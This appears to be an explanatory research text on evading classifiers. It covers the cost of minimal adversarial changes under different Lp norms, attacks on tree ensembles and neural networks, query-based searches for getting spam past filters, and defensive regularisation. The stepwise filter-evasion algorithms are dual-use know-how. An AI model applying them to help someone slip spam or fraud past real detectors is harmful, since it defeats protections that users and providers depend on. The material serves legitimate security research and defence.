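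The exponent $p$ affects only the objective. Moving a feature's value between two neighbouring thresholds does not change the score, so the attacker always stops at the nearest edge of an interval. Each feature therefore has few possible changes, and the program can calculate $|x_d-x_d^A|^p$ for each one in advance. Multiplying these values by $c_d$ adds weights with no extra difficulty. L∞ needs one additional variable for the largest change.

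The evasion test used 100 test images of the digits 2 and 6 that every classifier labelled correctly. An ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees had an error rate of 0.25% and a random forest of 80 trees 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for the linear classifiers. Yet the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel appeared to be the hardest to evade, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees. The figures for the trees are exact minima, while those for the support vector machine and the neural network are upper bounds, because the program could not represent these two classifiers and the researchers attacked them by ordinary search. The figure for a version of the boosted trees hardened against attack is also an upper bound. The solver had not finished after a day, so the researchers reported the best attack it found in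 an hour.

They also devised a faster search for L0, which repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest. To find that change without trying each one separately, the algorithm walks down each tree once, tracks which one-feature change would lead to each leaf, and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features.

Wang and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on p. Their results include ensembles of stumps, which are trees with only one question.

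| Classifier | L0 | p between 0 and infinity | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Sum of stumps | Little more than sorting | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Sum of trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single decision tree is easy to search because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. The attacker measures the distance from the base instance to every box with a passing score and chooses the nearest.

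For stumps, the lowest-cost change in the four-word example depends on p. Suppose the first feature has to move 8 units to lower the score by 4, and the others each have to move 1 unit to lower it by 2, 2 and 1. Under L∞, moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move, so the attacker can raise a common cap on all the moves until the total drop is large enough. A cap of 1 lowers the score by 5, which is too little, and a cap of 8 lowers it by 9, so the cost is 8. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this independence to calculate L∞ robustness exactly. Under L0, every changed feature counts equally, so the attacker takes the largest drops first and needs two features.

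Under L1, the changes to different features add up, so the attacker again faces the knapsack problem, with a minimum of 9. Wang and colleagues' proof for other finite p converts any knapsack problem into stumps in the same way, placing each threshold at a distance equal to the item's weight raised to the power 1/p. The problem is easy under L0 only when all features have equal weights; if each feature has a different weight, it is also a knapsack problem.

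Wang and colleagues certified stumps under L1 and other Lp norms with finite p by dividing the budget into small steps and filling in a dynamic programming table. Each entry is the lowest score an attacker could reach with the first j features and a given number of steps. Rounding always gives the attacker slightly more budget than they have, so the result is a safe lower bound on the score.

The L1 tests used five datasets, with 20 stumps per ensemble. They measured verified error, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong or the method can't certify. The method's verified error matched the exact figure on two datasets and was at most 0.1 percentage points higher on the other three, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than the exact computation. A related method for ensembles of 20 trees came within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figure. So although the exact problem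 is computationally hard, the methods lost very little accuracy on these small ensembles. The tests don't establish how they would behave with thousands of trees.

Exact L0 results for the same stumps, which had been trained to resist L∞ changes, were less reassuring. An attacker allowed to change one feature by any amount could cause errors on 95.6% of breast cancer records, every diabetes record and 4.5% of images of the digits 1 and 5. These figures include inputs that were already misclassified.

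### Neural networks and the L1 step

A neural network's gradient shows how fast its score changes with each feature. Near the input, the gradient can be used in place of w, so dividing m by the gradient's dual norm gives a first estimate of the minimal cost. This estimate can be too high or too low, because the gradient may change before the score reaches the threshold. Franceschi and colleagues' results extend to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

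Attackers usually correct for curvature by taking many small steps. In projected gradient descent (PGD), they take a step that should move the score in the right direction, return to the nearest point within the budget if the step went outside it, recalculate the gradient and repeat. For a linear score, the best step under L∞ moves every feature by the same amount, the best under L2 moves each feature in proportion to its gradient, and the best under L1 moves only the feature with the largest gradient.

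The L1 rule works badly on images because it changes only one value per step, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. It also ignores the limits on pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A common L1 budget for such images is 12, and no single value can use more than 1 of it. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved that the best step within these limits changes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, moving each to its limit until the budget runs out. This is the fractional knapsack problem, which ordering by ratio does solve. They calculated that, with a budget of 12, the step changes more than 24 values on average for a random image.

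Croce and Hein also corrected how L1 attacks bring a change back within the budget. Earlier attacks moved to the nearest point in the L1 ball and then clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.1, a step would raise them by 0.8 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.6. The nearest point in the ball raises them by 0.5 and 0.1. Clipping then cuts the first increase to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.2 of its budget. Croce and Hein instead move to the nearest point that satisfies both limits, which raises the values by 0.1 and 0.4 and uses 0.5 of the budget. Finding this point takes about as long as the old method.

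The attack starts by changing a fifth of the values at each step, then changes fewer as it approaches a good solution. A stronger version uses three times the real perturbation budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the real budget for the next 30%, and the real budget for the rest.

In tests on 1,000 images with 100 steps and an L1 budget of 12, this attack beat the other gradient-based L1 attacks on 11 of 12 classifiers. Croce and Hein then combined it with two other methods and re-examined defences with published L1 results. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 81.2% to 15.1%, though they had to retrain the classifier because the original was unavailable. Another's fell from 59.6% to 7.6%, and three defences trained against several distances at once fell by 3 to 7 points. The original figures came from weaker searches and greatly overstated the robustness of some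 classifiers.

The exception among the 12 classifiers labelled 79.4% of unaltered images correctly, and one gradient-based attack reduced that only to 74.5%. An attack that used random changes and the classifier's scores instead of gradients reduced it to 20.2%. The classifier's gradients were misleading, so a defender who tried only the first attack would have thought the classifier was almost immune to attack.

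These attacks give every pixel value the same weight. For a weighted L1 budget, Kireev and colleagues adapted the step that brings a change back within the budget. Their method shrinks the change to each feature by an amount proportional to its weight, stopping at zero, until the total cost fits. Suppose an update would lower all four features in the earlier example by 1, at a cost of 11, and the budget is 2. The method cancels the change to the feature with the largest weight and lowers each of the others by 0.67. If a feature has a higher weight for increases than for decreases, the method uses the weight for the direction in which the update moved it.

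### Searching by score gain per unit cost

PGD needs a gradient, and its steps can end at inputs that don't exist, such as a payment that is 60% from an iPhone. For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues search directly over real inputs instead. From the current input, the attacker considers every permitted change to one feature that stays within the budget, and makes the one with the highest

$$\frac{\text{improvement in the classifier's score}}{\text{cost of the change}}$$

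The attacker repeats this step until the input passes or no change within the cost limit remains. The search works on any kind of classifier because it needs only the classifier's score for each candidate. It also works with any cost function that adds up a separate cost for each feature. Numerical features must take values from a fixed grid. A coarser grid is faster to search but may leave out the lowest-cost attack.

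This rule does not always find the cheapest change. In the four-word example, it gives a total cost of 11 when 9 is possible. It recalculates the gains after every change, which helps when features interact, but it may still miss two changes that help only in combination.

Kireev and colleagues tested several design choices on the Twitter bot and card fraud data. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each stage, instead of one, took longer and left the success rate unchanged to the nearest percentage point. Ranking candidates by their improvement in score, rather than their new score, made more difference. On the fraud data with no cost limit, the search succeeded on 68.2% of inputs when it used the improvement and 53.8% when it used the new score divided by cost. On the Twitter data, the two success rates were almost equal.

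The researchers compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search, which examines inputs in order of increasing cost and therefore finds the cheapest passing input on the grid. On the fraud data, the greedy search's attacks on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, cost an average of 1.03 times the minimum. Across all three types of classifier, the median ratio to the minimum was 1 and the mean was 1.80, with a few attacks costing more than 100 times the minimum. An attacker could change only three features in this dataset, which made the exact search feasible and gave the greedy search few chances to make a mistake. The gap could be larger on the loan data, which has 28 changeable features.

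The greedy search also found lower-cost attacks than weighted L1 PGD and succeeded more often, even when PGD took 1,000 steps. Kireev and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely equivalent, because their cost model differs from those used in earlier attacks on tabular data. The greedy search is much slower. It can take thousands of score calculations and several seconds to attack one input, which is too slow for most training.

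Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, use a related search that picks a feature at random and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the classifier's score and the attacker's cost. For numerical features, the search reaches the minimum of that sum if the score is convex and both functions are smooth. Otherwise it may stop at a point that no single-feature change can improve, so they restart it from many random points and keep the best result. This guarantee of reaching the minimum also requires a strictly convex cost, which excludes L1.

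Both searches produce upper bounds on the minimum cost at the assumed prices. If the defender has deliberately underestimated the attacker's prices, a result of $30 could be above or below the real minimum, because low prices push the computed cost down and an imperfect search pushes it up. To claim that an attacker must spend at least $30, the defender needs prices no higher than the real ones and an exact or certified calculation. Uniform-cost search can provide the exact calculation when the dataset has few changeable features and the grid includes every value the attacker could use.

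## How p changes the number of queries an attacker needs

An attacker who can't read the classifier's rule has to learn about it through membership queries. For example, a spammer can open an account with the email provider, send it test messages and note which ones reach the inbox. The results don't show how close a message came to the threshold.

With so little information, the attacker usually aims for an input that the classifier passes and that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimal adversarial cost, so an ε of 0.1 allows up to 10% more than the minimum. Researchers call an attack efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features D, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. The attacker starts with the base instance, which the classifier flags, and one input that it passes.

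### Linear classifiers with continuous features

Lowd and Meek showed that when features can take any real value, an attacker can estimate a linear classifier's coefficients and use them to calculate the lowest-cost change. The attack has four steps.

1. Start from a flagged input and change its features one at a time to match the passing input. At some point the decision changes, and the feature that changed it must have a non-zero coefficient. This takes at most D queries.
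2. Use that feature as a reference and set the size of its coefficient to 1, since only the ratios between coefficients matter. Adjust the feature by binary search until the input barely passes, then move it one more unit in the same direction.
3. For each other feature, find how far it must move before the classifier flags the input again. If it must move by t units, its coefficient has a size of about 1/t.
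4. Divide each coefficient by the feature's cost weight, choose the feature with the highest ratio, and change only that feature in the base instance until the input passes.

The earlier filter scores the product's name, "free", "offer" and "now" at 4, 2, 2 and 1 points. The spammer's email is 6 points over the threshold, and the cost weights are 8, 1, 1 and 1. With "free" as the reference feature, the decision changes in step 3 when the spammer raises the name by 0.5, "offer" by 1 or "now" by 2, so the relative coefficients are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. Dividing these by the cost weights gives 0.25, 1, 1 and 0.5. The spammer lowers "free" by 3 at a cost of 3, which is also the best attack for someone who knows the filter.

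The search in step 3 would never end for a feature with a coefficient of zero. The attacker can use the cost weights to decide when to stop, because a feature whose coefficient is very small relative to its weight can't have the highest ratio. The attacker therefore tries one large change in each direction and ignores the feature if the decision stays the same.

Lowd and Meek proved that this attack gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any linear cost, using polynomially many queries. Each feature needs one binary search, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

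The choice of p makes little difference to the number of queries when the attacker can reconstruct the classifier. As Lowd and Meek point out, an attacker who has learned the classifier's exact parameters needs no further queries to minimise any well-behaved cost function. Close estimates of the coefficients are nearly as useful, since the attacker can put them into the dual-norm formulas for L2 or L∞. However, the stopping rule has to be stricter for those costs, because many small coefficients can add up. The choice of p matters much more for classifiers that the attacker can't reconstruct.

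### Yes-or-no features

If a feature records only whether a word is present, the spammer can't change it gradually to measure its coefficient. Even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect a linear classifier's decision is NP-complete, as the subset-sum example showed. But Lowd and Meek found an efficient attack that finds a set of changes costing at most twice the minimum, provided every change has the same cost.

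The spammer starts with an email that passes the filter and lists the ways it differs from the base instance. They then try to undo each change, or replace any two changes with a single new one, and keep the edit if the email still passes. Every successful edit lowers the cost by at least one. The search stops when no edit works.

To see why the result is within a factor of two, suppose the email must lose U points and the best attack does this with m changes. At least one of those changes must remove U/m points or more. Now suppose the search has stopped with more than 2m changes. Undoing any one of them would get the email flagged, so the others remove less than U points in total. There are at least 2m of these, enough to form m pairs, and the weakest pair must remove less than U/m points. The spammer could therefore have replaced that pair with the strong change from the best attack, so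 the search should not have stopped. (If the two attacks share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.)

The search can still end at a cost above the minimum. Suppose the email must lose 6 points, and the spammer has found three deletions worth 2 points each. Two other deletions worth 3 points each would also work. Undoing one of the current deletions would remove only 4 points in total, and replacing two of them with a 3-point deletion would remove only 5. Neither change is enough, so the search stops at a cost of 3, although the minimum is 2.

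This argument requires equal weights because replacing two changes with one might otherwise raise the cost. But the search does not depend much on p. With equal weights, a factor of 2 under L1 becomes a factor of about 1.41 under L2, and under L∞ the spammer's initial passing email is already optimal.

Some other rules on yes-or-no features are easier to learn. Suppose a filter flags an email only if it contains certain words and lacks certain others. Starting from a flagged email, the spammer flips each feature in turn and puts it back. The email passes exactly when the flipped feature is part of the rule, so D queries reveal the whole rule. The minimum-cost attack flips the feature in the rule with the lowest weight.

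### Attacking filters trained on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the yes-or-no attack on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both filters with almost 290,000 features on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. They set the thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate test emails, although the true error rate is probably lower because the labelling was inconsistent.

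The simulated spammer didn't know the full list of features and could use only English words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, or 1,000 random words. Adding or obfuscating a word cost one unit. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times, starting each run from one spam email and one legitimate email.

With 20 changes and 23,000 possible substitutes, there are 190 pairs to replace and over 4 million combinations, which would have taken too many queries to check. The researchers therefore grouped the changes into pairs and tested only those pairs, since at least one of them must be no better than average. They also recorded failed changes so the attack didn't try them again. These shortcuts preserve the factor-of-two guarantee.

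| Filter and word list | Median cost | Highest cost | Median ratio to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
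| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In all six settings, the worst attack had a cost of 1.5 times the minimum, within the guaranteed factor of two. The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. At one message per second, 261,000 queries take about three days and 6,472,000 take 75 days. Using the 1,000 most common words instead of the dictionary cut the median number of queries by about 90%, but against naive Bayes it raised the median cost from 23 words to 34.

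The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large coefficients. A few well-chosen words could change its decision, so the cost was lower and the attack had fewer changes to test.

The medians in the table exclude runs in which the attack failed at its first step. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, exchanging words between the bodies of the two emails never changed the filter's decision, so the spammer couldn't find any useful features. Lowd and Meek suggest, plausibly, that a real spammer could edit the subject line or begin with another pair of emails.

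Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. A spammer who knows some of the words that are common in legitimate email would probably need far fewer queries.

### Searching the corners of an L1 ball

Nelson and colleagues searched directly for a low-cost input that passes, without estimating the classifier. Their method applies to convex-inducing classifiers, for which either the flagged or the passed inputs form a convex set.

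Linear classifiers qualify because the flagged and passed sets are both convex. A filter that flags an email only when several linear scores all exceed their thresholds has a convex flagged set, and a network monitor that passes only traffic within a fixed distance of a normal pattern has a convex passed set. Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries, so an attacker benefits from avoiding it.

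Suppose first that the flagged set is convex and all L1 weights are one. Lowering one word count by 2 and another by 1 costs 3. This change lies on the line between two corners of the L1 ball of size 3, where one corner lowers only the first count by 3 and the other lowers only the second by 3. If the filter flags both corners, it must also flag every point between them.

The same argument works for any number of features. Every change with an L1 cost of C is a weighted average of corners that also cost C. An attacker can therefore test an entire L1 ball by querying its 2D corners, two for each of the D features. If the filter flags all of them, it flags the whole ball, and the minimal adversarial cost is at least C. If the filter passes any corner, the minimal cost is at most C. The test also works with unequal weights.

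The attacker then narrows the range by binary search. Suppose there are 100 features and the minimal cost is known to be between $1 and $100. The attacker tests all 200 corners at $10, the geometric mean of the two bounds. If the filter flags them all, the range becomes $10 to $100, and otherwise it becomes $1 to $10. Each round reduces the ratio between the bounds to its square root, so it falls from 100 to 10 in the first round and to 1.07 by the sixth. After those six rounds and at most 1,200 queries, the attacker has a passing input whose cost is within 10% of the minimum.

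In general, if $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the initial lower and upper bounds, the search needs at most

$$2D\left\lceil \log_2\!\left(\frac{\log(C^-/C^+)}{\log(1+\varepsilon)}\right)\right\rceil$$

queries. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, which gives the number of rounds, L. Greater precision is cheap because each round takes the square root of the remaining ratio.

The attacker can skip some queries. Once one corner passes at a given cost, the attacker can stop testing at that cost, because the upper bound has fallen. The attacker can also drop every direction whose corner the filter flagged at that cost. The filter flags both the base instance and that corner, so by convexity it flags everything between them, and nothing in that direction can pass at a lower cost.

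An attacker who wants an absolute margin instead of a percentage tests the midpoint of the range in each round. Getting within $1 of the minimum takes seven rounds in this example, or at most 1,400 queries. But how strict an absolute margin is depends on the unit of cost. If every weight doubles, a $1 margin becomes twice as strict, while a 10% margin stays the same.

The attacker can also start the search without useful bounds. To find an upper bound when the lower bound is $1, the attacker tests the corners at $2, $4, $16 and $256, squaring the cost each time, until one passes. To find a lower bound below $100, the attacker tries $50, $25, $6.25 and $0.39, which are $100 divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256. If one direction passes, the attacker moves to the next lower cost. If that direction is flagged, the attacker checks the others at the same cost. If the base instance lies exactly on the boundary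 of the flagged set, the minimal cost is zero and this search never ends.

#### Fewer queries in the worst case

An attacker could instead finish the binary search in one direction before starting the next. Nelson and colleagues note in their conference paper that this saves queries on some convex shapes and wastes them on others, so they combine the two approaches. The attacker makes about $\sqrt{L}$ steps in one direction, then tests all the other directions at the resulting lower bound. If they are all flagged, the range has shrunk considerably. If one passes, the first direction can't be the lowest-cost one, so the attacker drops it.

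This reduces the worst-case number of queries from order $DL$ to order $L + D\sqrt{L}$, but the benefit appears only at high precision. In the example with 100 features and six rounds, the detailed bound rises slightly, from 1,200 to 1,206 queries. With 20 rounds, enough to get within about 0.0005% of the minimum, it falls from 4,000 to 2,020.

No method can do much better as the number of features, D, grows. Nelson and colleagues proved that for any convex cost function and convex flagged set, every algorithm needs at least the larger of D and L queries in the worst case. With D queries or fewer, the flagged queries can't enclose any volume around the base instance, so there may still be a passing input at the initial lower bound.

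For linear classifiers, Nelson and colleagues suggest testing only one direction per feature, chosen by whether the known passing input has a higher or lower value than the base instance. This halves the number of queries but can miss the best attack. In the four-word example with equal weights, suppose that counts can be negative and that the known passing email has one more product name and five fewer copies of "free". The shortcut would test raising the product-name count but not lowering it. The lowest-cost change it could find has a cost of 3, although lowering the product-name count by 1.5 would be enough. The shortcut is safe if the attacker knows the sign of every coefficient, for example because every word on the list makes an email look more like spam.

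### Why L2 and L∞ can need far more queries

The corners of an L1 ball give a weaker guarantee under L2. If the filter flags every corner at a distance of 10, it flags the whole L1 ball of size 10. The largest L2 ball inside that ball is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$, so with 100 features it has size 1. The minimal L2 cost could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 10.

It can be as low as 1 even for a linear filter. If all 100 coefficients are equal, spreading the change evenly over every feature has a tenth of the L2 cost of changing one feature. An attacker who tests only the corners will never find this lower-cost change.

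To do better, the attacker has to test changes to several features at once. Suppose the filter has flagged every query with an L2 cost just below 10 and passed every query that costs 10 or more. Convexity guarantees only that the filter also flags everything between the flagged queries. The flagged set could be a sphere, which would make the minimal cost 10, or it could have a flat side in a direction the attacker hasn't tested, where an input with a much lower cost would pass.

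To be sure of getting within 10%, the attacker must leave no direction more than about 25 degrees from a flagged query. With two features, eight evenly spaced queries around a circle are enough. With three features, the attacker needs at least 22 queries to cover a sphere. Nelson and colleagues used a result on covering high-dimensional spheres to show that the number of queries must be at least

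$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

For 100 features and an accuracy of 10%, this is about $2\times10^{37}$.

The next table compares the number of queries that is always enough under L1 with the number an attacker may need under L2. Both numbers are for a convex flagged set and initial bounds that differ by a factor of 100.

| Features | L1 within 10%: enough | L2 within 10%: at least | L2 within a factor of 2: at least | L2 within a factor of 3: at least |
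|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,200 | $2\times10^{37}$ | 1.3 million | 321 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | more than $10^{379}$ | $2\times10^{62}$ | $3\times10^{25}$ |

Under L2, the lower bound on queries depends heavily on how close to the minimum cost the attacker needs to get. With 100 features, relaxing the target from within 10% of the minimum to within a factor of 3 reduces the bound from $2\times10^{37}$ queries to 321. An attack with 321 queries may not exist, since a lower bound only rules out attacks that use fewer. But with 100 features, the theorem gives little assurance against an attacker who will accept three times the minimum cost. With 1,000 features, even that target is out of reach in the worst case.

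Under L∞, the lowest-cost change may alter every feature. Each feature can go up or down, so with 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ combinations of directions. The attacker does not have to test them all, but Nelson and colleagues show that getting within 10% of the lowest cost takes at least $7\times10^{16}$ queries, because every combination must differ from some tested combination in at most nine of the 100 directions.

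This figure is smaller than the one for L2, but L∞ is not necessarily easier, because the two proofs are different and neither gives the exact number of queries needed. Applying the L∞ proof method to L2 gives a bound of only about $10^{10}$, compared with $2\times10^{37}$ from the sphere argument.

For p above 1 in general, Nelson and colleagues leave a gap between the precision they prove is hard to reach and the precision that corners guarantee. The table shows this gap for 100 features.

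| Exponent | Exponentially many queries needed to get within | Corners guarantee a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | any factor below 1.26 | 4.64 |
| p = 2 | any fixed factor | 10 |
| L∞ | any factor below 2 | 100 |

In general, the first limit is $2^{(p-1)/p}$ and the second is $D^{(p-1)/p}$. For p = 2, the sphere argument rules out an efficient method for any factor that stays fixed as the number of features grows. For other exponents above 1, the preprint does not settle whether an efficient method exists for factors between the two limits.

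When the flagged set is convex, the search uses the same number of queries for p below 1 as for L1 and can reach any precision. The cost ball for p below 1 is a star that lies inside the diamond formed by its corners. If the filter flags all 2D corners (two for each of the D features), then by convexity it also flags the whole diamond, including the star.

### When the passed inputs form a convex set

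Testing the corners of an L1 ball is less useful when the set of inputs that pass is the convex one. Suppose a monitor passes only readings within a small circle centred 2 units above the base instance on each of two features. As the L1 ball around the base instance grows, the middle of one side reaches the circle while all four corners are still outside it. An attacker who tested only the corners would wrongly conclude that the ball contained no passing input.

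Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala to this case. The attacker follows these steps to check whether any passing input has a cost of at most C.

1. Start from a known passing input and take a random walk through the passed set. At each step, choose a random direction and jump to a random point along it that still passes. After enough steps, the end point is close to a uniform random sample from the passed set.
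2. Repeat the walk to collect many samples. If any of them costs at most C, the attacker has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, average half of the samples to estimate the centre of the passed set. Cut the set in two with a flat boundary through that centre, and keep the side that contains the cost ball. The cost function determines the angle of the cut, so this takes no queries.
4. Continue sampling from the part that remains. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of its volume. If the remaining part becomes very small without producing a cheap enough input, the attacker concludes that there probably isn't one.

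The attacker combines this test with a binary search on C. Each walk takes on the order of $D^3$ steps, each cut needs on the order of $D$ walks, and there are on the order of $D$ cuts, so the total is about $D^5$ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is probabilistic and requires the passed set to have some thickness in every direction.

Such a search is efficient in theory but often impractical. With 10 features, $D^5$ is 100,000. With 100 features, it is 10 billion, compared with 1,200 for the corner search. Even at 1,000 queries per second, 10 billion queries would take almost four months.

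However, the method works for every p of at least 1, including L∞. It requires only a convex cost ball and a flat boundary that separates the ball from any point outside it. The difficulty that L2 and L∞ cause when the flagged set is convex therefore does not arise when the passed set is convex.

For p below 1, the ball isn't convex and the method doesn't apply. Minimising such a cost over a convex set is generally hard, although some special cases may be easy.

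| Exponent | Flagged set convex | Passed set convex |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Efficient for any precision | No general efficient method |
| p = 1 | Efficient for any precision | Efficient for any precision, at about $D^5$ queries |
| p above 1, including L∞ | Exponential for high precision | Efficient for any precision, at about $D^5$ queries |

The only exponent with an efficient search in both columns is p = 1. In the abstract of the journal version, Nelson and colleagues also identify p = 1 as the case that is generally efficient for both kinds of convex set. An attacker who doesn't know which set is convex can run both searches and keep the result with the lower cost.

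### Query counts as a defence

An attacker with an L2 cost may not need a near-optimal input, so the $10^{37}$ queries it could take to find one may not deter them. If an email that passes the filter costs $10 and a successful attack is worth $25, the spammer can send it without knowing whether a $2 version exists.

In the difficult case of the proof of the L2 bound, the filter flags every input closer to the base instance than a fixed L2 distance, and the attacker already has a passing input at exactly that distance. That input is optimal, so the attacker needs the enormous number of queries only to rule out other filters that would have given the same answers but pass an input closer to the base instance.

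The bounds also describe the worst classifier in a family. An attacker who knows that a filter is linear can estimate its coefficients and find a good L2 attack efficiently. The exponential bound applies when the attacker knows only that the flagged set is convex. To rely on this bound, a defender would have to show that the actual classifier resembles the difficult cases and that the attacker can't narrow down what kind of classifier it is.

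A defender also cannot make a filter safer by measuring it with a different p, because the exponent describes the attacker's losses. If each changed word adds to a spammer's losses, the corner search applies to them whatever distance the defender uses in testing.

The efficient attacks also rely on generous assumptions. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker submit any feature vector, although a real spammer must write an email that produces it. Their L1 results further require that features can change by as much as necessary. In the four-word example with each word occurring once, deleting any single word removes at most 4 of the 6 points. The corners that would pass have negative word counts, so the corner search finds nothing, even though deleting both the product's name and "free" would work. For word counts, the spammer may need a search that combines changes, like Lowd and Meek's.

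The classifier must also give consistent answers throughout the search. Nelson and colleagues list noisy responses, partly unknown features and filters that learn from the queries as open problems. Lowd and Meek ask whether what an attacker learns about a filter will still be useful after it is retrained. A daily update could interrupt a three-day attack, though a spammer might still benefit from words that remain effective after the update.

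Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that searching outwards from the base instance makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. The corner search sends hundreds of messages, each differing from the same spam email in one feature. A provider that compares incoming messages could notice the pattern and block the account before the search finishes, whichever cost function the spammer is trying to minimise.

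## Training a classifier against a chosen cost

After choosing a cost function, a defender can train a classifier to raise the cost of evasion under that function. For a linear classifier, the defender can use the dual norm to decide which coefficients to limit. For other classifiers, the defender usually has to simulate attacks during training.

### Limiting the coefficients of a linear classifier

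Suppose a spam email scores m points above the filter's threshold. An attacker with a budget of e can lower the score by up to e times the dual norm of the coefficients, so the email stays flagged only if m is larger than that amount.

Many training methods use the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is at least one point on the correct side of the threshold and rises by one for every point it falls short. If the attacker can alter the email before the filter sees it, the loss becomes

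$$\max\big(0,\; 1-m+e\times\text{dual norm}\big)$$

The defender therefore wants a large margin and a small dual norm. If the attacker's cost is weighted L1, the defender should limit the largest ratio of coefficient size to cost weight, $|w_d|/c_d$. If the cost is the weighted maximum, the defender should limit the sum of these ratios.

The table shows the minimal adversarial cost for two example filters. Both give an email a margin of 6, and every cost weight is one.

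| Coefficients | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25) | 2.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 |

Spreading the coefficients evenly quadruples the L1 cost of the attack, because no single word now removes more than 2.25 points per unit. The L∞ cost stays the same because the coefficients still add up to 9.

With unequal cost weights, the best coefficients against an L1 attacker are proportional to those weights. If the product's name has a cost weight of 8 and the other three words have 1 each, coefficients of about (6.55, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82) also add up to 9, but they raise the L1 cost to 7.33, compared with 2.667 for equal coefficients. The filter should rely most on the features that are hardest to change, provided they also distinguish spam from legitimate email.

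These comparisons hold the margin fixed, but in practice changing the coefficients also changes the margin. Doubling both leaves the cost of evasion the same.

Many training methods already penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, a technique called regularisation. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses a theorem by Xu and colleagues to connect these penalties to attacks. Suppose an attacker has a total budget of C to divide among all the training examples. Under mild conditions, the largest total hinge loss they can cause is the ordinary loss plus C times the dual norm of the coefficients. No attack can add more, because lowering an example's score by one adds at most one to the loss. The attacker can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on an example that already falls short of the margin.

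The standard support vector machine penalises the L2 norm of its coefficients, so it is suited to L2 attacks. Penalising the largest absolute coefficient suits L1 attacks, and penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients suits L∞ attacks. But C is a budget for the whole training set and doesn't guarantee a minimum cost for any particular email, so the defender still has to calculate those costs after training.

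### Sparse and evenly spread coefficients

Penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients tends to set many of them to zero, which makes the classifier sparse. A sparse classifier is easy to interpret, and it runs quickly and needs little memory, which is useful on a phone. But it may depend on a few words that a spammer can easily change. Penalising the largest coefficient tends to make the coefficients equal in size, so the classifier is not sparse.

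Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise called the octagonal penalty, because the set of coefficients with a penalty of at most one is an octagon when there are two features:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_d|w_d|\;+\;\rho\,\max_d|w_d|$$

Raising ρ towards 1 makes the coefficients more even, and lowering it towards 0 makes them sparser.

They compared this penalty with four others on spam and on malicious PDF files. The spam filters used 200 yes-or-no word features, and the PDF detectors used counts of 114 keywords. For each dataset, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, trained on half, and attacked the malicious examples in the other half. They repeated this five times. The simulated attacker knew the classifier completely and tried to change as few features as possible.

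As the theory predicts, detection declined most slowly for the classifier that penalised its largest coefficient. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with much sparser coefficients. The samples were small, but the ordering also appeared in an illustration with a handwritten digit. There, the classifiers with the largest-coefficient and octagonal penalties resisted L1 changes better, while the standard support vector machine and the classifier whose penalty combines absolute and squared coefficients resisted L2 changes better.

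The PDF test also shows why evenness alone can mislead. Demontis and colleagues measured evenness as the sum of the absolute coefficients divided by D times the largest, which gives 0.25 for (9, 0, 0, 0) and 1 for four equal coefficients. The octagonal classifier scored lower on this measure than the standard support vector machine but was more secure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Only adding keywords with negative coefficients could help the attacker, so the evenness of the positive coefficients was irrelevant.

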